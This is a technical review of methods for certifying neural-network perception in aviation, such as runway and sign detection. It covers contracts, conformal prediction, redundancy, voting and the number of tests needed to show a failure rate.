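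The safety analysis put the detector at level C and allowed it a failure probability of 0.0001 per approach. To keep the example simple, Durand and colleagues described the domain by only two quantities, the angle of the descent path and the distance to the runway, which ranged up to 4 nautical miles. They stopped the estimation early, after 33 iterations, to show what an applicant should do when a model misses its target. The unfinished estimate of the failure probability was 0.0058, or 58 times the limit.

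Durand and colleagues suggest that the developers could improve the model where it fails, as long as they don't train it on the certification images, fly the test points to validate the simulator, or narrow the domain. They say that activating the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, for example, would meet the 0.0001 requirement.

They give no recalculated figure for the narrower domain. In their model, about 18% of the probability lies beyond 2 nautical miles, so the narrower domain would meet the limit only if more than 98% of the estimated failure probability lay in that 18%. This is possible, since distant runways are small and hard to see, but 33 iterations are weak evidence for it.

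Narrowing the domain also shifts work to other systems. An aircraft flying at 70 metres per second is about 53 seconds from the runway when it is 2 nautical miles out, and another system has to guide it to that point.

The estimate also does not match the requirement because it concerns individual combinations of distance and angle, whereas an approach passes through many distances. If a detector always fails beyond 3.5 nautical miles, every approach that starts at 4 nautical miles includes a failure, even if those distances make up a small share of the domain. An applicant would have to define which failures, and how many in a row, make an approach unsafe.

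#### Searching for hidden failure conditions

Two quantities leave out most of what can go wrong in an image. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*, searched more widely for failures in AirTrack, a system that detects other aircraft with a camera. They listed three times of day, four levels of cloud cover, six backgrounds, four seasons and five kinds of weather, which gives 1,440 combinations.

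An AI agent picks a combination that it expects to make AirTrack fail. An image generator produces the scene, and the software adds the motion of a real aircraft from recorded video. AirTrack then processes the result, and a statistical model records whether AirTrack failed. In a fixed share of steps, this model overrides the agent and chooses the next combination. The search found failures faster than a search with random overrides, and it found many more failures than the agent did without overrides. Letting the agent decide when to consult the statistical model worked much worse, partly because the agent sometimes repeated a test.

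In a simpler trial with coloured digits, the search did best when the failures followed a pattern, such as one colour missing from the training data, and less well with ten unrelated gaps. Isolated, unexpected failures are therefore still the hardest to find, and the search can't find conditions that the human experts left off the list.

A failure on a generated image also needs to be confirmed on a real one, since the generated image may be unrealistic. The method is best at refuting a contract or showing where its assumptions need tightening. A search that finds no failures doesn't provide a failure probability.

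### From a safety target to a target for the model

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works out how good a network has to be, whereas the methods so far assess how good a given network is. Its example is a network that looks for "no entry" signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the pilots.

A faulty warning is a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety analysis gave missed signs a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ because an average flight passes two signs. The system has time to process 12 images of a sign and confirms it if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, then

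*P*(sign missed) = Σ from *i* = 7 to 12 of C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result stays within 2 × 10⁻⁴ as long as *p* is at most 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. If five detections were enough, *p* could be as high as about 0.17, but false alarms would be more likely.

The derivation treats 12 outputs of one network as independent votes. This seems to turn a demanding safety target into a modest one, because a network that misses one image in ten is easy to build. Pai acknowledges that the outputs are not independent, because the images show the same sign moments apart.

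Suppose that 1% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in all 12 images, and that it misses the others in 9.1% of images. Its average miss rate per image is 10%, as required, but it overlooks 1% of signs altogether, which is 50 times the safety target.

Pai answers that the independence assumption is used only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the finished component with realistic, correlated images. One of the requirements is the original target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, which the faded-sign network would fail. This defence is fair, but it means the per-image target only guides designers and can't replace testing whole encounters with signs. Showing with 95% confidence that a component meets the original target takes about 15,000 independent signs without a miss. Pai also leaves false detections for later work and says that omitting them makes the requirements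 too optimistic.

#### How many test images a bound requires

To choose the size of the test set, Pai uses a *generalisation bound*, which limits how far a network's true error rate can be from the measured one. EASA's research project on approving machine learning, whose results EASA published in 2024, made generalisation guarantees one of its three main themes. Pai's version comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

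*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With at least *n* independent test images, the probability that the two rates differ by more than ε is at most δ. Pai sets δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.012, half the distance between the required 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, which gives *n* = 26,393. The images must be representative of real use and must not have been used in training. A network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on others, so a bound based on training results must also allow for this.

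The bound requires no assumption about where the errors occur, but it takes a large number of tests. Halving ε quadruples *n*. For a landing function with a limit of 0.0001, setting ε to half that limit would require about 1.5 billion images. Testing directly for failures requires far fewer tests at such low rates. About 69,000 independent tests without a failure would show, with the same 99.9% confidence, that the rate is below 0.0001.

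### Conformal prediction

A detector can have a very high mean average precision and still break the contract that the next stage depends on. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* tested the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 on images of landing approaches, and they scored 97% and 98%. When a box also had to contain the whole runway, the scores fell to about 1%. The boxes overlapped the runways closely but nearly always cut off an edge, and the next stage can't find a corner that lies outside the box.

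*Conformal prediction* adds a margin to the box without changing the network:

1. The developer sets aside calibration images in which the runway's true position is known.
2. For each image, the developer measures how far each side of the predicted box would have to move to enclose the runway.
3. For each of the four sides, the developer picks a margin that would have been enough in all but a share α/4 of the images.
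4. In use, the software moves each side of every new box by its margin.

The enlarged box then contains the whole runway with probability at least 1 − α, regardless of the network's design or the distribution of its errors. The proof requires that the new image come from the same conditions as the calibration images. The study chose α = 0.3, so the target was 70%.

| Detector | Ordinary mAP | mAP if the box must contain the runway | Share of runways fully enclosed |
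|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 96.9% | 0.8% | – |
| YOLOv5 with fixed margins | 92.7% | 56.9% | 77.1% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.1% | 1.3% | – |
| YOLOv6 with fixed margins | 95.1% | 55.8% | 75.7% |

The method met its 70% target with average margins of only 7 to 9 pixels per side. But 70% is far below what a landing requires, and about a quarter of the runways still extended beyond the box. A developer can choose a smaller α, but this requires larger boxes and more data. For α = 0.0001, the method would need at least 39,999 calibration images. With only that many, each margin would equal the largest error in the set, so a single badly placed box could make every later box too large to be useful.

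The rate is also an average. A guarantee of 95% coverage is consistent with 99% coverage in ordinary light and 19% in low sun, if low sun accounts for 5% of images. The 95% figure would then be nearly irrelevant to an approach into low sun. Calibrating separately for low sun would help if the aircraft can recognise the condition.

Two other studies use conformal prediction for tasks other than drawing bounding boxes. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies it to a simulated taxiing task in which a network assigns each camera image to one of 15 aircraft states. A conformal method can return several possible states instead of one, which lets a controller look for an action that is safe in all of them. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) combines conformal prediction with a prediction model to monitor safety during test flights.

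### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* starts from the errors that the controller can tolerate. For each true state *x* of the aircraft, such as its position and heading, it defines a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

- *Conformance:* in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
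- *Correctness:* the aircraft stays within its safety limits whichever estimates from *M*(*x*) the controller receives.

If both correctness and conformance hold, the whole system is safe. Engineers can prove correctness with ordinary mathematics, because it involves only the controller and the motion of the aircraft. The proof also covers feedback, in which a wrong estimate changes the flight path and therefore the next image. Conformance involves the network, and engineers have to establish it from data. Larger sets are easier for the network to conform to but harder for the controller to tolerate.

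Li and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated camera-guided landing that began 2.3 kilometres from touchdown at a height of 120 metres. The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun varied. Their algorithm learned a contract from 40,000 samples and calculated every path the aircraft could then take. Whenever any path left the safe region, it divided up the starting positions, removed the light conditions with the worst errors and tried again.

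After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of light conditions for which it could prove correctness. All 30 random simulations within these conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the excluded conditions broke the safety limits.

An assumption about light is hard to write by hand because the effect of the sun's angle depends on the ambient brightness. In bright conditions, sun at a certain angle produced so much glare that the network could no longer detect the runway. At the same angle in weaker ambient light, the network worked reliably because the sun made up for the dimness. A limit on the sun's angle alone or on brightness alone would have been either unsafe or needlessly strict.

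The proof of safety requires full conformance, but the network achieved 92.4%. For the other 7.6% of samples, the estimate lay outside *M*(*x*), so the proof does not cover them. Conformance was higher along the simulated flights, at 98.6%, and the one flight that left the calculated region still met the safety limits. But 30 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10%. For one wider set of starting positions, the algorithm found conditions in which all 30 simulated landings failed.

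#### Using the contract during operation

The aircraft's true state is unknown in flight, so the aircraft can't look up *M*(*x*). *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reverses the contract for road vehicles. Its method calculates the set of true states that could have produced the network's estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. If the camera system reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 35 metres, the controller acts as though the car were 22 metres away.

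Miao and colleagues simulated 45 driving scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The correction made 33 of them safe and increased the average completion time in those 33 by only 2.8%. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to a reversed contract that didn't fully match the network's behaviour. They had used another neural network to learn that contract from data, so the safeguard has some of the same weaknesses as the component it corrects.

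Transferring this to landing would take more work. For a car following another, the shortest possible distance is the obvious worst case. An aircraft on approach can be too high or too low, and correcting for one makes the other worse. If no single correction is safe for every position the aircraft might be in, it has to go around.

### When conditions differ from those in the contract

Peper and colleagues try to include the risk of a wrong assumption in the guarantee. They build a model of the perception system from data, using ranges of possible error probabilities instead of single values, and calculate the worst case within those ranges. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that the model still covers what happens there. They conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the new environment fits the model, and if it does, a run is safe with a probability of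 at least 1 − β.

With β = 0.001 and γ = 0.2, an engineer could claim 99.9% safety with only 80% confidence. Wider ranges in the model would raise the confidence but weaken the safety claim. This is better than a fixed assumption because unfamiliar conditions visibly weaken the guarantee. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic task and a simulated car climbing a hill, so its value for aircraft has not been shown. It also needs data from the new environment to adjust the guarantee, which doesn't help an aircraft that first encounters that environment during its current approach.

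*CUBICS* (2026) deals with averages by writing a separate contract for each situation and combining the contracts into an overall guarantee. It attaches a degree of uncertainty to each contract, so a situation with little data gets a weaker claim. In principle, a perception component's guarantee can then serve as evidence for the next component's assumptions. The study tested only single components and left such chains for future work.

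More precise contracts need more data. Showing a failure rate below 0.0001 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. Showing this separately for each of the 1,440 combinations in the AirTrack search would take about 43 million.

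## Voting and contracts applied to the same landing function

Durand and colleagues allowed their runway detector a failure probability of 0.0001 per approach, but their unfinished estimate put it at 0.0058. Voting and contracts are two ways to close that gap. The calculations below treat 0.0058 as the chance that one network gives a wrong position during an approach. This simplifies what the estimate measured, so the results are illustrative and do not measure the real detector's reliability.

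Some wrong position estimates would also do no harm. In taxiing simulations, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* found that large network errors were a poor indicator of failure of the whole system.

### Voting among two or three networks

If three such networks fail independently, a majority vote fails with probability

3 × 0.0058² − 2 × 0.0058³ ≈ 0.0001005

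This is just over the limit, but it includes approaches on which the networks give different wrong answers and the voter can detect the problem. Wrong outputs alone might therefore stay within the limit.

If all three networks share 10% of their failures, the beta-factor model gives

0.1 × 0.0058 + 3 × (0.9 × 0.0058)² ≈ 0.00066

or more than six times the limit. The shared failures account for 0.00058 of this.

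If two networks feeding a comparator fail independently, the probability of an undetected error is at most 0.0058², or 0.000034, which is about a third of the limit. However, exactly one network is wrong on about 1.2% of approaches, and the comparator then gives no output.

*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) gives the worst-case error of a majority vote when nothing limits how the failures coincide. If each of *K* channels gives an answer that misses the truth with probability α, their majority can miss it with probability up to α*K*/⌈*K*/2⌉, where ⌈*K*/2⌉ is *K*/2 rounded up. For three runway networks this is 0.0058 × 3/2 = 0.0087, which is worse than the 0.0058 for one network alone. This worst case occurs when each network shares half of its failures with each of the other two, as in the earlier example of low sun, fog and a wet runway.

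| Result per approach | Independent failures | 10% of failures shared | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three fails | 0.0001005 | 0.00066 | 0.0087 |
| Comparator passes a wrong position | up to 0.000034 | up to 0.00061 | 0.0058 |
| Comparator gives no output | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.012 |

The comparator's two worst cases cannot occur together.

The comparator is sure to meet the limit only if its networks share no more than about 1.2% of their failures. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, state the same condition in terms of the correlation ρ between two networks' failures. Both networks are wrong with a probability of about ρ*p* + *p*². Here, a correlation of 0.01 makes that probability 0.00009, just inside the limit, but they note that correlations this low are rare in nature.

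The correlations they measured, on handwritten letters and small photographs, ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation for letters from 0.71 to 0.58, while changing the architecture made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.6, two runway networks would both be wrong on about 0.0035 of approaches, 35 times the limit. The classifiers they tested were wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so these correlations may not apply to much better networks, but the correlation would have to fall a long way to reach 0.01.

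### Narrowing the domain or improving the network

A developer with one network can exclude conditions from its contract until it fails on no more than 0.0001 of the remaining approaches. The cost depends on how concentrated the failures are:

| Failure rate in the excluded conditions | Share of approaches excluded |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5.7% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 0.58%, the same as everywhere else | All |

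The contract therefore leads to fewer lost approaches than the comparator only if the network fails about half the time or more in the excluded conditions. However, the approaches lost to the contract are easier to plan for. An operator can work out before take-off that the sun will be low on arrival and choose another runway, whereas a comparator may withdraw the position when the aircraft is 30 metres above the ground.

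Durand and colleagues suggest using the detector only within 2 nautical miles, which would rule out no approaches as long as another system can guide the aircraft to that point. Limits on light and weather are more restrictive. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* assumes clear daylight, no adverse weather and an unobstructed view of the runway. An operator that made 30% of its landings at night would lose all of those under such a contract, and more in winter.

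For the contract to work, the aircraft also has to recognise the excluded conditions. If its monitor misses a tenth of them and the aircraft keeps using the network, the failure rate rises to about 0.0007, almost the same as for three voting networks that share 10% of their failures.

Published guarantees often leave out this kind of assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of work on computer-controlled machines, found that safety guarantees seldom came with explicit assumptions about perception, and that guarantees of every type rarely came with explicit assumptions about neural networks.

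The alternative is to improve the network without narrowing the domain. A single network would have to become 58 times as reliable, while three voting networks that share 10% of their failures would each have to become about six times as reliable, reaching a failure probability of roughly 0.001. This is an advantage for voting, provided that the shared fraction does not grow as the networks improve.

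### The number of tests needed

A system that fails on 0.0001 of approaches has a (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ chance of completing *n* independent approaches without a failure. This chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 approaches, so completing that many without a failure shows with 95% confidence that the system meets the 0.0001 limit. The calculation is the same for one network and for three networks with a voter.

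Recording 30,000 approaches would be a large task but a possible one. Durand and colleagues report that Xwing's cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week. At 400 a week, a detector running in the background on every flight would record that many approaches in about 17 months.

However, a system that only just meets the limit would almost certainly fail the test. Three independent networks with a voter, with a failure rate of 0.0001005, would have a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, a system would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 280,000.

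Voting reduces the number of tests only if engineers may assume the networks fail independently. They could then test each network against a limit of about 0.0058 instead of the whole set against 0.0001. This takes about 700 failure-free approaches for each of the three networks by Gottschalk and colleagues' method. For road vehicles, their most favourable estimate falls from 1.5 trillion labelled images for a single system to 52 million for two independent ones, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

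Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as many tests as showing that the whole system meets its limit. For a limit of 0.0001, their formula gives about 27,000 tests.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) shows how to combine separate tests of the channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. In the worst case, two channels have exactly the same failures, so a test of either could reveal them, and the two sets of tests can be added together. A pair that fails only when both channels fail needs 15,000 tests of each, or 30,000 in total. A majority vote of three different channels needs 15,000 tests of each, or 45,000 in total, because in the worst case only two of the three share the failures, and testing the third adds nothing.

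The method requires every channel to pass all its tests. That suits the nuclear protection software it was written for, but a network that fails on 0.58% of approaches would fail about 87 times in 15,000. For networks that sometimes fail, engineers have to run all the channels on the same approaches and count how often the voted output fails.

All these figures assume that the test approaches are independent and representative. A cargo airline often lands on the same runways in the same weather, so its approaches are partly repeats. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that allow for doubt about whether tests are independent.

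The mix of conditions can matter even more. Bishop and Povyakalo address this problem in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. Suppose that 1% of the 30,000 test approaches are in low sun, compared with 5% of approaches in service. The 300 failure-free tests in low sun are consistent with a failure rate of 1% there, which would add 0.0005 to the overall rate, five times the limit. This error can affect both a vote and a contract, but it is easier to notice if the contract lists low sun as a separate condition.

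### Arguments for independence

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe how engineers justified multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels in a real protection system. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, and so 10⁻⁶ for the pair. They accepted that the failures might be somewhat dependent, but believed both figures were pessimistic enough to compensate. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers did not show that their caution about each channel's failure probability outweighed their optimism about independence.

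They ask the assessor to state a probability that the channels are no worse than independent. If that belief is wrong, the most pessimistic assumption is that the second channel adds nothing. With 10% doubt, two runway networks are then both wrong with a probability of up to

0.9 × 0.0058² + 0.1 × 0.0058 ≈ 0.0006

Successful tests reduce the doubt. With these figures, the method needs about 600 approaches in which the networks are never both wrong to bring the expected failure probability below 0.0001. If the initial doubt is 50%, it needs about 4,200.

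This is far fewer than 30,000, but it supports only a claim about an expected value, which is weaker than a 95% confidence bound. Most of the reduction comes from starting with 90% confidence that the two runway networks fail together no more often than independent networks would. An assessor who has seen the correlations between image classifiers has little reason to start with that much confidence.

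*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a better argument for multiplying probabilities. It pairs a complex channel, which has some probability of failure, with one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults. The pair can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one contains a fault. Whether the simple channel contains a fault depends on its design and does not change with the light or the weather, so hard inputs do not undermine the multiplication as they do for two ordinary channels.

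With a network at 0.0058, the pair would meet the limit if the chance that the simple channel is imperfect were below about 1.7%. But Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand...*, stress that the bound applies only where the second channel is simple enough for perfection to be plausible. No runway network is that simple, but a short program that compares the position with a satellite fix and an airport map might be, for large errors such as choosing the wrong runway. The argument therefore supports adding a trusted monitor much more than adding another network.

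Networks that use different sensors can be expected to share fewer failures because their inputs differ physically. To approximate different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues gave networks views of three-dimensional digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation between failures more than their other methods did, but not enough to achieve the savings possible with independent failures. They caution that the result does not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and radar.

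### Contracts on coincident failure

No published study appears to apply voting and contracts to the same aircraft function and compare the results. But the two methods are complementary, because a contract can exclude the conditions in which networks tend to fail together, and a vote can mask the scattered errors that remain.

Suppose that excluding about 5% of approaches removes 90% of one network's failures. Its failure rate on the rest is then about 0.0006, still six times the limit. A vote among three such networks that share 10% of their remaining failures would fail on about 0.00006 of approaches. Exclusion and voting therefore meet the limit together, though neither is enough alone. The failure rate would exceed the limit if the networks shared more than about 16% of their remaining failures, and the digit classifiers described earlier shared 40% or more.

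A combined design could use four contracts:

- **Domain:** monitors disable the networks outside the stated conditions.
- **Channel:** within those conditions, each network is wrong on at most 0.0006 of approaches.
- **Coincident failure:** two or more networks are wrong on at most 0.00009 of approaches.
- **Voter:** if at least two positions are correct, the output is correct.

This leaves 0.00001 for failures of the monitors and the voter's hardware. The voter's contract is the easiest to justify because AP and colleagues have a machine-checked proof for a similar component. The channel contracts alone would guarantee only 0.0009, by the worst-case formula for three voting channels.

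Most of the argument therefore depends on the coincident-failure contract. Showing with 95% confidence that the contract holds takes about 33,000 approaches, slightly more than testing the whole system. Engineers gain a record of which networks and conditions the result covers, so if they retrain one network, they know that the old evidence about coincident failures no longer applies.

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) uses formal verification to choose groups of classifiers that are less prone to simultaneous errors, even on deliberately altered inputs. This can help a designer choose between combinations of networks, but it does not give a failure rate per landing approach.

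*Pacti* (2023), a tool for calculating with contracts, uses the contracts for a whole vehicle and its controllers to calculate the detection rates that perception must achieve. Its example is a car, but an engineer could try to derive a limit on coincident failures in the same way. Such tools need contracts that allow for occasional failure. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023) modelled an autonomous aircraft taxi system in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System* and listed probabilistic contracts for imperfect components among the research still needed.

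Bansal and colleagues prove a related result for road vehicles. Their trusted safety layer can use information from ML functions without losing its guarantee, as long as those functions are independent of the one the layer protects against. The proof assumes this independence, so engineers still have to establish it by other means. The nearest aviation example is the runway alignment system by Paul and colleagues, which has three channels and a structured safety argument but no measured rate of coincident failure.

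### Which approach suits which task

The best reason to vote is that networks make errors nobody predicted. A voter can reject an output that differs from the other two, whatever the cause, but a contract cannot exclude an unforeseen condition. If the other two networks are right, guidance also continues without interruption, which matters most when the aircraft is too low to switch to another system. A single network, however good its contract, cannot satisfy the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

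Contracts address failures that voting cannot correct because all the networks share them. If every network fails in low sun, the only remedy is to keep the aircraft from relying on them in those conditions, which a contract specifies. Engineers can also calculate how many approaches this restriction would rule out before the aircraft enters service. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that shared failures are the larger problem, so a designer should probably narrow the operating domain first and then decide how many networks to run within it.

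| Task | Conditions that decide | Better starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory display | A pilot can check the output and do without it | A contract for one network, with a comparator if wrong advice could mislead |
| Collision avoidance from a stored table | Engineers can list every input and its correct answer | A contract checked on every entry |
| Unpiloted landing | Nobody can take over, and nobody can list the inputs | A contract that limits the domain, with dissimilar channels and a trusted monitor inside it |

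A second network may not be worth adding for an advisory display. In the taxiing example by Pai, the pilots watch for "no entry" signs themselves, and the alert is an extra protection in case they are distracted. Fenn and colleagues think a single ML channel may be acceptable for functions with minimal safety requirements but is unlikely to be acceptable for those with moderate or higher requirements.

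In collision avoidance, whether voting helps depends on where the inputs come from. The safety nets by Christensen and colleagues correct every known error in a stored table, so voting among networks that copy the same table could only protect against hardware faults. If a camera has to find the other aircraft first, a second detector with a different sensor could help, and the system should probably react if either one reports an aircraft.

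Unpiloted landing needs both voting and contracts, and Durand and colleagues intended their detector to work alongside other checks. Conventional software checks the shape of the runway and looks for sudden jumps in position, and other systems compare the result with satellite and radio guidance. They also mention running several vision-based landing algorithms in parallel and checking them against each other. The satellite and radio comparisons are the most useful against failures with a common cause, because glare in a camera does not affect a radio signal.
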